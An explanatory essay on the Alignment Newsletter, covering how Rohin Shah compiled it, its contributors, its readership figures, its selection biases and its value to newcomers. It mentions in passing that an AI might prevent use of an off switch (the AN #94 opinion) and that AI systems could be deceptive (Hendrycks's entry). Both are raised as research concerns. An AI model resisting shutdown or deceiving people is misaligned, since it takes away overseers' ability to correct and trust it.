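# The Alignment Newsletter's influence on AI alignment as a research field

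## What the Alignment Newsletter was and how each issue was made

The Alignment Newsletter was a roughly weekly email digest of research on AI alignment. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, sent the first public issue on 9 April 2018. The audio edition, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, carried the last issue, number 173, on 21 July 2022. Each issue listed new papers and blog posts, summarised many of them, and usually commented on their value. The same entries went into a searchable public spreadsheet.

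AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* introduces the problem through DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", an old command on the Symbolics Lisp Machine. A programmer who got an error could type DWIM, and the machine would guess the intended instruction. The guess was right surprisingly often. Some researchers define alignment more narrowly. In a post that Shah summarised in the newsletter's second issue, Paul Christiano used the word only for building an AI that is *trying* to do what humans want, so an aligned system could still make mistakes.

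A field is legible when an outsider or newcomer can find out what its problems are, who works on them and what they have found. Alignment did badly by this standard in early 2018, partly because its literature was scattered across many venues, and someone who followed only one would have missed most of what appeared in the others. The newsletter's second issue, a week after the first, covered OpenAI's charter, an academic paper on reinforcement learning policies that people can read as programs, one programmer's account of reproducing a research result, several blog and forum posts by Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, and the monthly newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. The venue column of Shah's spreadsheet shows the same spread. Work on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a classifier) appeared on the preprint server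 arXiv, at machine learning conferences and on the blogs of Google and Berkeley's AI lab. Work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how a system reasons and chooses, appeared almost entirely on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

The newsletter began as a way to save a few colleagues some reading. Shah recalled in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) that someone at a CHAI seminar suggested the group take turns finding new papers and sending them round. Shah already had a system for this and summarised papers for his own notes, so he offered to do the whole job. He added a quick summary of each item and a note on when a colleague should read the original. For a little under two months, the emails went only to CHAI. By the fourth email, Shah had realised that he could not summarise everything he found, and he started sending some links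 without summaries.

Shah began with a private trial because he thought of people's willingness to try new things as a common resource that a half-finished newsletter would use up. He reasoned that readers who had already seen a few alignment newsletters fizzle out would be unlikely to subscribe to another. So he polished the format first and privately committed to continuing for at least six months, as long as other people found the newsletter valuable. He later admitted that he could not point to any good outcome of the commitment, though he still thought it was right. His one regret about the launch was that he had not studied other newsletters, such as the general AI digest Import AI, more closely beforehand. He might have learned from them at the start that readers wanted opinions and fuller summaries.

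### From spreadsheet to email

Shah produced the newsletter from a spreadsheet, using a script he wrote to turn its rows into an email. He had built a private version of the spreadsheet before the first public issue, to replace a Google Doc of readings. He told readers that they probably knew him as the person who summarised a pile of papers every week, but that he preferred to be seen as the person who maintained a giant spreadsheet and "incidentally also sends out a changelog", a list of what has changed since the last version.

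Shah found material for each issue through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site that helps readers filter arXiv's papers. By April 2019 Arxiv Sanity, his main source for academic work, had more or less stopped working for him, and Twitter kept showing him controversy instead of research. Choosing pieces took less time than reading and summarising them. In the EA Forum comments on the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah told a reader that he could decide in about five minutes whether a piece belonged in the newsletter.

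Each item then became a row in the spreadsheet, with columns for the title, authors, venue, year, issue number, summariser, summary and opinion, as well as any prerequisites and further reading. The script grouped the items by a category column, and a separate mark placed an item in the highlights, the opening section. A highlighted piece had to be something that most technical alignment researchers would benefit from reading. An excellent paper full of practical tips on training from human feedback might not qualify, because many researchers never work with such systems.

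In the summaries, Shah wrote what the authors would agree with. He usually left out claims he thought were wrong, but if one was central to the piece, he reported it and typically put his disagreement in the opinion. He could write anything he believed in the opinions, except that from the beginning he kept strong criticism out of the public issues. He predicted that, about nine times in ten, talking to the authors would improve a bad impression of their work. He put severe comments in a version of the email that only CHAI received, and the script removed them from the public version.

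Authors often saw summaries of their work before subscribers did. In spring 2020 Shah posted his planned summary of John Wentworth's essay "Alignment as Translation" as a comment on the essay. Wentworth approved it but pointed to his earlier answer on why low-level models of the world were the right thing to think about. Shah had meant low-level simulation only as an example of how an AI might represent the world, so he reworded the sentence to say that the AI's concepts "could be very alien to us", and mentioned such simulations in brackets as one possibility. In several further exchanges, the two argued about whether an undo button would solve most of the problem.

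The script raised an error if a row had an opinion but no summary, or if the summariser's name was not on the list of people who wrote for the newsletter. When a second writer joined, Shah added one column and changed a few lines of code. Later, after months of copying links to earlier entries by hand, he added a tag that looked up an entry and linked to it, which is why the issues contain so many references such as "(AN #17)". Shah (2019), in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter*, estimated that the remaining work of proofreading, updating the database and sending the newsletter took about half an hour an issue. The text also went up on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and was announced on Twitter.

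The spreadsheet was useful even without the emails. Shah suggested that readers use it in three ways: look through the relevant category when starting a literature review, search for a new paper by name before deciding whether to read it, and search for a concept to find other writing on it. He thought concept searches were most valuable for ideas from outside academia, because Google Scholar already covered the academic ones. That seems right, since the writing outside academia had no other index. Shah consulted the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, but he had chosen the categories and read most of the contents, so this is weak evidence about how much anyone else used it.

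It also had gaps. It contained little from before 2018, and Shah often skipped good work in agent foundations because he found it hard to understand. In that category, ten consecutive entries for posts from 2018 and 2019 list a title, an author and a venue but no summary.

### Inside issue 94

Wentworth's essay led AN #94, which Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), the running index of issues on LessWrong, lists under the title "AI alignment as translation between humans and machines". The issue summarises eight items. It begins with a pointer to the spreadsheet, followed by the highlights section, which contains only Wentworth's essay. The entry gives the title, the author and the words "summarized by Rohin", then describes the argument in two paragraphs. Wentworth argued that as AI systems approach omniscience, the scarce resource becomes a good interface for people to specify what they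 want, and that the hard part is translating between human concepts and whatever concepts the machine uses. Shah then wrote, under the label "Rohin's opinion", that he liked the view but doubted that translation was *the* central problem. If it were, he would prefer to address it with an off switch, but an AI that is optimising for something might prevent anyone from using the switch.

After the highlights the categories take over, in a fixed order that runs from technical alignment to general AI progress:

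| Heading in AN #94 | What stood under it |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations | One post by Jessica Taylor, as a bare link |
| Learning human intent | A paper on imitation learning, and two on a Minecraft competition |
| Handling groups of agents | Jesse Clifton on AI systems that act for rival principals |
| Forecasting | A post on why scientists publish openly, applied to AI development |
| Miscellaneous (alignment) | Asya Bergal's takeaways from interviews with optimistic researchers |
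| Other progress in AI | Robots that learn to move by copying animals |

The imitation learning entry is the only one Shah did not write. It is signed "Zach" and includes a list of prerequisites. In his opinion on the paper, Zach praises the mathematics but complains that the authors never removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered (an ablation). Readers could tell from the signatures whose opinion they were reading.

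The newsletter's entry on the Minecraft competition shows how it separated summary from opinion. Teams had to train agents to obtain a diamond with limited computing power and a limited set of human demonstrations. According to the summary, no team succeeded, one got as far as an iron pickaxe, the last milestone before the diamond, and the top nine teams all restricted the actions their agents could take. In the opinion, Shah said he was surprised that teams using no human demonstrations made the leaderboard, but qualified this by noting that the second-placed team, which used only demonstrations, scored 42.41 points, while the eighth-placed team, which used none, scored 8.25.

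All of this made the emails long. In *Ai Newsletters*, Rosie Campbell (2018), who worked at CHAI, recommended the highlights section to people short of time. Shah called the early format a giant wall of text, and the newsletter did not get a proper visual design until March 2020.

### From advertisements to explanations

Looking back after three years, Shah sorted his summaries into advertisements and explanations. An advertisement states the problem and the result so that readers can decide whether to read the paper. An explanation also gives the key insight that makes the result work, defines the jargon, and adds examples, so that readers don't need to read the paper.

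The early issues served largely to advertise new work, since Shah's original aim was to tell researchers what had come out that week and help them choose what to read. In the second issue, his opinion of the article on reproducing a research result was mostly advice about who should read it. He thought people who regularly did deep reinforcement learning would gain little, but everyone else should have a look. He also remarked that anyone who had nodded along with the summary of Christiano's post on defining alignment might not get much more from the original.

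The summaries then grew longer. Shah said he did not know exactly why, but by 2019 he wanted the longer ones to be more useful than a paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion together. In a field with a scattered literature, short summaries helped readers find relevant work. Longer ones could also spare them reading it, though readers then relied on somebody else's understanding of it. The newsletter continued to publish both kinds. In AN #94, the entry on Bergal's interviews names three takeaways and refers the reader to the post, while the entry on Clifton's paper, a few items earlier, explains step by step its whole argument about how two AI systems with different principals can fail to coordinate.

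Some issues were devoted entirely or mostly to a single subject. The highlights of AN #62 summarized a paper arguing that adversarial examples exploit real but fragile patterns in the data, followed by six published responses, and gave Shah's view of most of them. AN #80 covered the argument that AI risk might be solved without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. Later, AN #121 explained an attempt to forecast transformative AI from biological comparisons, and AN #127 explained Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a formal way to describe how one might draw the line between an agent and its environment. In a 2021 survey, readers rated the long summaries slightly below the ordinary ones. This surprised Shah, since people had gone out of their way to praise the long ones, and he expected to write fewer of them.

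### Contributors and hours

For the first few months Shah wrote everything. In September 2018 Richard Ngo volunteered to summarise papers on a range of topics, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon after to cover robustness and uncertainty. In mid-October, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #28* (2018) opened with a highlight signed "Dan H", on unrealistic assumptions in research on adversarial examples.

Shah and two helpers did not keep up with the literature, which grew quickly once the Alignment Forum launched. In April 2019 he considered paying summarisers or letting anyone submit a summary, but decided he would rather cover a smaller share of the literature. Four months later he had changed his mind. By then the newsletter had slipped to one issue a fortnight, and he had a backlog of more than 100 articles that he would probably have wanted to send out. He also thought he had become worse at presenting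 other people's positions as they would, because he had developed firm views of his own. He advertised for writers who were likely to contribute at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month, and required applicants to submit a sample summary and opinion. He also looked for a publisher to take over the half-hour of assembly and any design and publicity work he had never got round to.

According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), by the end of September 2019 the newsletter had eight active summarisers, everyone who helped could choose to be paid, and Georg Arndt had become the publisher. Sawyer Bernath later joined Arndt in publishing it. As Shah had wanted, the newsletter returned to a weekly schedule and took less of his time, and training the newcomers was easier than he had expected. But by April 2021 more than half of the contributors had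 stopped writing summaries and the rest wrote them only occasionally, so Shah was again writing most of the text. He chose not to recruit another round because by then he was summarising fewer articles and picking them more by his own view of the field.

The best figures for how long the newsletter took to produce are Shah's own estimates from its first year. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he estimated that each issue took about 15 hours of his time, plus two to five hours from Ngo and Hendrycks combined, and that hespent 700 to 800 hours in total that year. These estimates are consistent, since Shah lists 52 issues before the retrospective, and 52 issues at 15 hours each comes to 780 hours.

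Much of that was reading he would have done anyway. At first, when he wanted to read many papers for his own benefit, the newsletter added only four or five hours a week. A year later he wanted to read fewer papers, and the extra time had doubled to between eight and ten hours a week. By his count, the newsletter took 300 to 400 extra hours over the whole year, about as much time as he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including their papers, posts and talks.

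One reader on the EA Forum suggested that editing the newsletter could soon be a full-time job. Shah replied that a full-time editor would roughly double its length, and he was fairly sure that people already did not read all of it. He also did not want the job, because he suspected that for a full-time researcher like himself, an extra hour of alignment research was more valuable than one spent summarising other people's.

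## Did it give researchers a shared picture of the field?

Those hours were worthwhile only if other researchers benefited from the newsletter. Of the benefits Shah listed in the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he cared most about helping technical researchers learn about parts of the field outside their own. The evidence on whether they did supports three different views.

On the most favourable view, the newsletter was the field's common reading list. Shah wrote in 2019 that "nearly everyone in the field is reading the newsletter". A reader on LessWrong said they did not know how they would find all the relevant new papers and posts without it. On the EA Forum, another reader called it "a pretty prominent clearinghouse" for academic alignment research, and suspected that a good share of its subscribers got such news mainly from it. Shah agreed, and said it amplified ideas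 strongly among AI safety researchers and much less among anyone else. If all this is right, researchers who trained robots from human feedback and those who proved theorems about decision-making would at least have heard of the same papers each week.

Shah was often more doubtful. He thought it "entirely possible" that the newsletter did not widen researchers' reading at all. In that case it had improved only his own reputation, CHAI's and the field's, which he said would not have been worth his time. He kept writing it because people in the field kept thanking him, although he did not have a clear idea of what they were getting from it. In April 2021 he said he was still just as unsure.

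Another objection is that the newsletter gave researchers who relied on it one person's view of the field. Shah chose the items, wrote most of the summaries and drew up the categories. The more people read the newsletter, the more serious this objection becomes.

### How far it reached

The mailing list had 141 subscribers by the second issue and 238 by the fourth. It gained 112 more in the week in July 2018 when the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage tweeted about his favourite newsletters. Shah did no publicity after the launch, so the later growth came mostly by word of mouth. By December 2021 the list had more than 2,600 subscribers.

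He published open and click rates twice, and multiplying them by the number of subscribers gives a rough count of the people behind them:

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| People opening an issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| Click rate | 10–15% | about 4% |
| People clicking a link | about 90–130 | about 100 |

Between 2019 and 2021, the number of people opening an issue roughly doubled, while the number who clicked a link stayed near 100. The share of openers who clicked fell from between a fifth and a third to about a tenth.

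Clicks may have fallen because readers were losing interest. Shah thought that the keenest people had subscribed first, and that many who lost interest never unsubscribed but stopped opening the emails, filtered them, or opened and immediately closed them. Or the summaries may have become good enough that fewer people needed the originals, which would make the fall a sign of success. Shah had moved towards summaries that explained a paper's key insight. Each issue also contained fewer items to click on.

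The email statistics can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't show whether a reader closed an email satisfied or bored. Readers' ratings slightly favour the second explanation. When Shah surveyed them in 2021, they gave the regular summaries 4.27 out of 5 and the newsletter as "a source of interesting things to read" only 3.91. He had also stopped sending links to papers he had no time to summarise, since hardly anyone seemed to click on them. The open rates may also be unreliable. Early in the pandemic they jumped between below 20% and above 40%, with nothing in between, and Shah didn't know why.

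Shah estimated in 2019 that if most technical safety researchers and most strategy and policy researchers had subscribed, they would number only 100 to 200. About 450 people opened a typical issue, so nearly everyone in the field could have been reading it, but this doesn't prove that they were. Shah also looked up 25 subscribers at random. He placed four in the community concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and described two more as AI researchers sympathetic to that concern. The same proportion of all 889 subscribers would be about 210 people. That is close to the number expected if most of the field had signed up, but the sample is tiny and not everyone in that community does research.

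A later survey is harder to reconcile with near-universal readership. In June and July 2022, just as the newsletter was ending, Daniel Filan, who hosts the alignment podcast AXRP, asked people which of 24 resources they had spent more than half an hour on and how useful each had been, from 0 to 4. Respondents paid to do technical alignment research gave the newsletter an average of 3.2. Only AI Safety Camp, a programme in which people try out research together, scored higher. But Filan also published each resource's average rating multiplied by the number of people who rated it. For this group, the newsletter's figure was 19 or lower, so at most six of them rated it, while nine rated conversations with researchers at conferences.

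The newsletter did better in the broader group of people who spent some of their time on technical alignment problems. By the same arithmetic, about 16 of them had used it, slightly more than the 14 or so who rated conversations. These are small numbers of volunteers, and the newsletter had barely appeared for months. Still, the results suggest that by 2022 a working alignment researcher could easily have spent less than half an hour on it, and that those who had spent longer thought highly of it.

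### What readers said, and mostly did not say

Shah was struck by how little response the newsletter got. Excluding one CHAI colleague he talked to often, he got a comment on its content about once every three or four weeks. Comments were also sparse on LessWrong, where Shah's index shows none on 34 of the first 52 issues and 47 of the next 121. AN #80, on the case for optimism about AI risk, drew 95 comments, and no other issue drew more than 20.

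He was unsure what to make of this. He reasoned that someone would surely have told him if he had been wrong, so perhaps what he wrote was reasonable. But if he was only telling people what they already believed, he wasn't achieving much. He thought he was most likely telling readers things they hadn't known but agreed with at once, and he worried that people don't learn much that way.

The LessWrong reader who depended on the newsletter for new papers had a more mundane explanation for the lack of comments. Most subscribers read the newsletter by email and would never see a comment, and those who did see one might not care about that paper. The reader also felt less need to correct Shah because he avoided strong negative opinions. They suggested posting each important paper separately on the Alignment Forum, with its summary and opinion, so that people interested in it could discuss it there.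 Shah thought this was worth trying but expected very few other people to comment. The reader's explanation is plausible, so the lack of comments is weak evidence that nobody was learning from the newsletter, though it does show that researchers weren't debating each other there.

In the 2019 retrospective, Shah linked to a three-minute survey, mainly to find out how the newsletter helped technical researchers, but he does not seem to have published the results. He did publish the results of the 2021 survey, which had 66 responses, at least one of them a duplicate. Judging by the names people gave, researchers in the field were considerably more likely to respond than the typical reader. Respondents rated the newsletter as a whole at 4.47 out of 5, higher than any single part of it. Shah explained that people subscribe if they value even one or two parts, and different readers value different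 parts.

The written answers bear more directly on whether researchers shared a picture of the field. By far the most common answer was that the newsletter helped readers keep up with the field, especially with articles that did not appear on the Alignment Forum. Shah had hoped for this benefit but could not confirm it in 2019. However, readers who liked the newsletter enough to answer a survey would say this, and they made up less than 3% of subscribers. Nobody measured whether researchers who subscribed knew more about neighbouring subfields than those who did not.

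### Whose map it was

The newsletter had gaps in agent foundations and pre-2018 work, and its coverage also became less complete as the literature grew. At first, Shah tried to cover most of the good work in a few subfields he considered especially relevant, above all reward learning (getting an AI system to work out what people want). As he learned more, he became interested in more subfields than he could keep up with. By 2021 he relied on quick judgments of how exciting a paper was likely to be. He still tried to cover nearly every good new paper directly about alignment, but he left out many good papers that were merely relevant to it.

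Those judgments increasingly reflected his own theory of the problem. In spring 2019, Shah wrote that he chose articles partly by how well they agreed with his understanding of alignment, and that other researchers would probably pick quite a different set. He told readers that the newsletter had become a worse overview of the field than it used to be, though he still thought it pretty good. When he advertised for contributors that year, he admitted to "idiosyncratic beliefs" and hoped more writers would bring in more diverse opinions. The summarisers CHAI announced that September probably did so while they kept writing.

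Shah also required an article to contain a conceptually new idea that the newsletter had not already covered, along with decent evidence that the idea was true, useful or worth considering. He said he usually wouldn't include a replication, though he might if he doubted the original result. Over several years, this rule would give readers a better picture of what people had proposed than of which results had held up.

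Shah's policy against strong criticism also affected the picture of the field that readers got. He distrusted his first impressions and did not want to alienate people. He also thought the newsletter probably shaped the views of a significant fraction of people thinking about AI safety, so he wanted to give space to views he disagreed with and not attack what would "inevitably be a strawman" of them.

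Shah acknowledged that the policy had costs. Because he was not saying everything he believed, he was more likely to give a wrong impression by accident. The newsletter also lost disagreement, which is one of the main ways research advances, but he did not mind this because he could argue on the Alignment Forum, by email or in person. The first cost seems more serious for subscribers. Shah thought the opinions were probably the newsletter's key feature, because authors naturally think their own ideas are important and an uninvolved researcher can put them in perspective. But he shared his harshest assessments only with CHAI, so everyone else saw a somewhat kinder picture of the field than the one he held.

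Sometimes the only person commenting on a work in the newsletter was someone who had written it. Shah worried that his own posts got no fresh perspective there, and saw no easy solution. The Alignment Newsletter Podcast's *Alignment Newsletter #167* (2021) opened with *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a list of research problems by Dan Hendrycks and three co-authors. Hendrycks wrote both the summary and the opinion, and Shah added no opinion of his own. Hendrycks's opinion is several times longer than the summary and is partly a manifesto. He argues that more than a third of machine learning researchers should work on safety, and that the alignment community must stop its "textbook territorialism" and welcome people who don't post on its forums.

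"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" was written for the wider machine learning community, so it avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and kept existential risk mostly implicit. In the newsletter, Hendrycks made clear that he was an author of the paper and explained how each of its problems related to that risk. He argued, for example, that detecting anomalies could help expose deceptive AI systems and engineered microorganisms. An alignment researcher would have learned more from this entry than from a neutral summary, but would have had to look elsewhere for an independent assessment of the paper's list of problems.

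Shah warned readers in 2021 not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work, even if they deferred to him completely. He wrote that he often misjudged how important a piece was, even by his own understanding of alignment. Highlighting a piece also did not mean that he expected it to do the world the most good. It is hard to know how many readers followed this advice.

### The risk of agreeing too easily

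The harm that worried Shah most was an information cascade, in which people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it, and their agreement then looks like more evidence than it is. If the whole field read that a claim was true, each researcher might become too confident in it after seeing that all the others believed it too.

He was not very worried. Each issue contained so much that he doubted any single idea could spread through the field this way, since some people would always forget it. He thought the danger came from big ideas that he repeated often. His best example was his general opposition to how Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, framed the problem. But after a year of newsletters, their approach still seemed quite prevalent among researchers. He would also have been surprised if established researchers had changed their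 minds on such a big question just because their colleagues had, though he acknowledged that they might give their colleagues' views too much weight.

This makes cascades less of a worry, but it weakens the case for the newsletter as a common reading list. If researchers forgot most of the individual ideas and did not change their minds about the big ones, the newsletter probably gave them only a rough shared sense of who was working on what.

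A LessWrong reader thought the risk very low for other reasons. The reader argued that Shah clearly separated his opinions from the claims he was summarizing, which discouraged uncritical agreement. The reader also expected some agreement in a healthy field and thought this community was unusually alert to cascades. Shah replied that he was happy for his opinions to spread when they were right, but worried about what happened when they were wrong, particularly among researchers reading outside their own area. He pointed out that readers can tell a journalist from the people the journalist writes about and still agree uncritically with what the journalist writes. He granted that the analogy was imperfect, but was not confident that the safeguards the reader described were enough.

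The reader suggested fixing this with more writers and, ideally, two different opinions on the same paper. Recruiting contributors partly achieved this for a time.

### Other maps of the same field

Researchers could also get an overview of the field from the *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, which an author writing as Larks published annually from 2016. It reviewed the year's research one organisation at a time and compared it with each organisation's budget, mainly to help donors. In the Alignment Newsletter's *A new AI x-risk podcast and reviews of the field* (2020), Shah called that year's edition of Larks's review a "stark demonstration" of how much work his newsletter did not cover. Their coverage differed partly because Larks included organisations working on other existential risks, while Shah concentrated on technical alignment.

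Larks's review also reflected one person's view of the field. In the 2021 edition, Larks told readers to assume a possible conflict of interest over every organisation it covered. A commenter asked why neither that edition nor the previous one mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can reason about a world too complex for it to model exactly. MIRI had named the theory among its most interesting public work of 2020. Larks replied that perhaps it should have been included. Shah had already summarised it at length, although his coverage of agent foundations was thin.

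In early 2020 Shah wrote the *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, his own account of what had happened in the field. He chose from about 500 articles and linked to more than 300, favouring conceptual insights and mostly leaving out papers whose main contribution was a better score on some metric. The review came closer to a picture of the field than any weekly list could, but it drew heavily on the newsletter, for which he had already summarised most of the articles.

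*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) covers research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Riedel and Deibel aimed to include every formal paper on the subject that 17 organisations had produced since 2016, about 360 items, and added some 570 others less systematically. They asked the organisations for lists of their publications, which Shah did not do. They left out papers that would probably have been written without any concern about transformative AI, and this excluded much of the work on adversarial examples that the newsletter regularly covered.

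The database was weakest on blog posts, where the newsletter was strong. Riedel and Deibel said they had collected blog posts haphazardly. The database was also not a fully independent check on Shah's selection, because they named the newsletter and its spreadsheet among their sources. Shah recommended the database to anyone who wanted a sense of the people and organisations in the field, which he mostly left out of his own summaries.

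Eight months later, *AI Safety Papers* (2021) introduced a search site that Gooen had built on the database for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, with the newsletter's summaries alongside the papers. One researcher who tried it found little on their own topic and could not find OpenAI's well-known post "AI and Compute", but was delighted by the summaries because commentary on a paper was so hard to find through Google Scholar. Shah asked Gooen to rename the "Shah blurb" column, since other people had written some of the summaries. He also wanted each summary to link to its original issue so that people could read the opinion as well.

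## Did it help newcomers learn the field?

Newcomers usually don't know what to look for and rely on a mentor to tell them what to read, so databases and annual reviews are less useful to them than to people who already know the field. In the *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, Shah suggested that the newsletter could partly replace a mentor by letting people entering AI safety build up their knowledge "without requiring mentorship". He had not expected this benefit to be large when he started, and a year later he was unsure how much it mattered.

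He also gave reasons to doubt that the newsletter helped newcomers. He usually wrote for technical safety researchers, relying on jargon and intuitions he did not explain. He tried to make his explanations work for both mainstream AI researchers and people at MIRI, but both groups were professionals. He called the newsletter "technical and insider-y" and would have guessed that outsiders struggled with it, though a few readers had told him it was reasonably easy to follow.

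In the last issue, AN #173, Shah summarised a DeepMind paper on how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. He showed why the two exponents in the formula must add up to one, then explained that with ten times the computation, one should train a model 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times as much data. Anyone comfortable with algebra could follow this. But his opinion then discussed what the result meant for "bio anchor approaches (AN #121)" and their "neural network paths". Readers who had never heard of these had to look them up in an issue published 52 issues earlier.

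### How many readers were newcomers?

The best evidence on who subscribed is the full breakdown of Shah's random sample of 25:

| Shah's category | People |
|---|---|
| Researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 |
| Could not easily be found | 5 |
| Existential risk community | 4 |
| Students | 3 |
| People interested in AI and existential risk | 3 |
| AI researchers sympathetic to concern about existential risk | 2 |
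| People involved with AI startups | 2 |

Three students in 25 would mean about 107 among all 889 subscribers, but the sample was so small that the true number could easily have been 25 or 275. Some people in the other categories may also have been moving towards the field. Shah had met eight of the 25 and heard of two more. He found it very hard to work out why the rest had subscribed.

A LessWrong reader suggested that people hoping to become alignment researchers could account for all of the newsletter's subscribers. The annual survey of effective altruists (people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good) got about 2,500 responses, from which the reader estimated that the community had roughly 10,000 people. About 16% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, which the reader rounded up to 2,000 people across the community. The reader guessed that half of those were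 considering a career in the field, which gives 1,000 people, close to the number of subscribers.

Shah found this roughly plausible but said it didn't match his experience. He would have guessed that 100 to 200 people were trying to enter the field, though he allowed that there might be a large group he never met, or that he and the reader meant different things by a career in it. The match with the subscriber count is weak evidence. The reader assumed that the survey reached between 10% and 70% of the community, and across that range the same calculation gives anything from about 300 to 2,000 people. The sample also doesn't fit well, since about a quarter of it were researchers with no visible interest in existential risk.

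### How beginners used it

Shah thought of four reasons why outsiders might subscribe. The only one he found plausible was that they might understand more than he expected. He also considered that they might ignore the summaries and just collect links, feel they understood when they didn't, or enjoy belonging to an elite that could read the jargon.

A second-year college student replied that the last one "might be me at this point". But the student also described something close to learning without a mentor, looking up anything unfamiliar in a summary and having "begun to organically build a useful knowledge base" that way. The student planned to spend more time deciphering the newsletter over the summer, and said that even skimming it was reassuring and reminded them how interesting the field was. Shah thought this was a great way to use the newsletter. The student had also attended AI safety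 research meetings at college, so wasn't learning entirely alone.

Lay readers wanted less from it. One did not understand most issues in detail but browsed them to keep a rough view of the field, and planned to go back through the archive if they took up the subject seriously in a few years. Another said the newsletter was "hits-based" for them, meaning that an entry worked when it used an analogy or model they already understood. Seeing where the newsletter's opinion differed from a paper's view also helped that reader keep an overall picture of the field in mind.

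A third, who worked on infrastructure for technical people, read it sporadically and asked for an overview once a quarter or once a year. Shah suggested picking the most interesting papers from the annual literature review and reading their summaries in the spreadsheet. This was probably better advice for a beginner than subscribing, because the weekly emails covered papers as they came out, regardless of what the reader needed to learn first. Shah said he did not think he added much value for people who skimmed.

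All of these readers liked the newsletter enough to comment on its anniversary, and people who gave up on it early presumably didn't comment. A later comment comes from someone who had found it hard. After taking an introductory course in 2021, they told the organisers that without the course they would not have known where to start with material they didn't understand, such as the newsletter. The course had helped them "no longer feel overawed".

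Filan's 2022 survey supports the same conclusion. Among people trying to move into a technical alignment career, only the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours had a higher total score (average rating times number of raters) than the newsletter. The newsletter's total was 76 and its average rating was at most 2.7, so at least 28 of these people had used it. The same calculation suggests that about 21 had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online reading course.

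The survey also asked how likely people were to recommend each resource to a friend who was entering the field and had not read widely. On a scale from 0 to 4, the would-be researchers gave the course 3.7 and the newsletter 2.6 or less. Paid alignment researchers also gave the course 3.7 and the newsletter 2.8 or less, although they gave the newsletter 3.0 as a recommendation for their peers. The survey may overstate the newsletter's reach, because AN #172 had asked subscribers to fill in what appears to be the same survey, but that would not explain why respondents rated the course higher for beginners.

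Newcomers could also use the newsletter to find work. AN #172 carried nine job notices, some covering several roles, and an advertisement for a research prize that didn't require knowing how to program. In AN #173, Shah strongly recommended Charlie Rogers-Smith's guide to careers in technical alignment and said it was much more detailed than the FAQ he used to send people.

### Audio and Mandarin

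Volunteers made the newsletter available as a podcast and in Mandarin. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read the issues aloud for the podcast, whose final two episodes ran for 6 and 17 minutes. Xiaohu Zhu translated issues into Mandarin, and Shah posted copies on the newsletter's main page, hoping more AI researchers in China would read them.

Shah's retrospective has no audience figures for the podcast or the translation. The podcast probably helped people who would not have read a long email, and the translation removed a barrier for some readers. But both kept the newsletter's text and its assumptions about what the audience already knew. In Filan's survey, would-be researchers rated Miles's own videos 3.4 as a recommendation for beginners, well above the newsletter.

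### A course with a fixed order

AGI Safety Fundamentals began with a conversation in November 2020 between Richard Ngo and organisers at EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group. The alignment reading group in Cambridge discussed one paper or post at a time. Regular members had large, random gaps in their knowledge, and keen newcomers tended not to come back. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum.

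Dewi Erwan, who ran the course, said that until then people had learned the field by spending months or years reading random blog posts by themselves, trying to work out who was working on what and why it mattered. If this description is right, the newsletter had not made the field understandable to beginners, though it had been running for more than two and a half years when the course was conceived.

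Ngo and Erwan tested the first version on leaders of local AI safety groups in early 2021. By Ngo's count, the summer round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. In the version that followed, groups of four to six people, matched by their knowledge of machine learning and safety, met with a facilitator for an hour and a half a week. They worked through eight weeks of readings, first on what artificial general intelligence is, then on how its goals might go wrong, and then on proposed solutions. Afterwards, they did a project of their own.

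Even with this help, summer participants often said afterwards that they were still confused about inner and outer alignment. Roughly, outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI the right objective in training, and inner alignment is the problem of making sure the AI adopts it. In AN #172, Shah called an objective "outer misaligned" with only a brief explanation.

### What the course took from the newsletter

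The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, adapted from an early version of the syllabus, has about 35 optional readings. Three are summaries by Shah or from the newsletter. They cover a report by Eric Drexler, Ajeya Cotra's report on when transformative AI might arrive, and Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*.

Only the link for Russell's book leads to an issue of the newsletter, AN #69. The Cotra link goes to a comment under the report on the Alignment Forum. The comment was probably an advance draft of the newsletter's summary, since AN #121 covered the report and Shah often posted such drafts for authors. The adapted list is an imperfect guide to Ngo's original. It includes the Cotra summary in two successive weeks with identical exercises, apparently because someone split one week into two.

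Shah's summary of Drexler's report was a separate forum post, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019), which he said he wrote because the report was 210 pages long. Drexler expected general intelligence to arrive as a collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources, rather than as a single agent with its own goals. Shah organised the summary around a sceptic's questions, such as whether superintelligent services would be just as dangerous, and marked his disagreements as "My opinion". For example, he doubted that separate services would remain competitive, because systems trained end to end had tended to beat structured ones.

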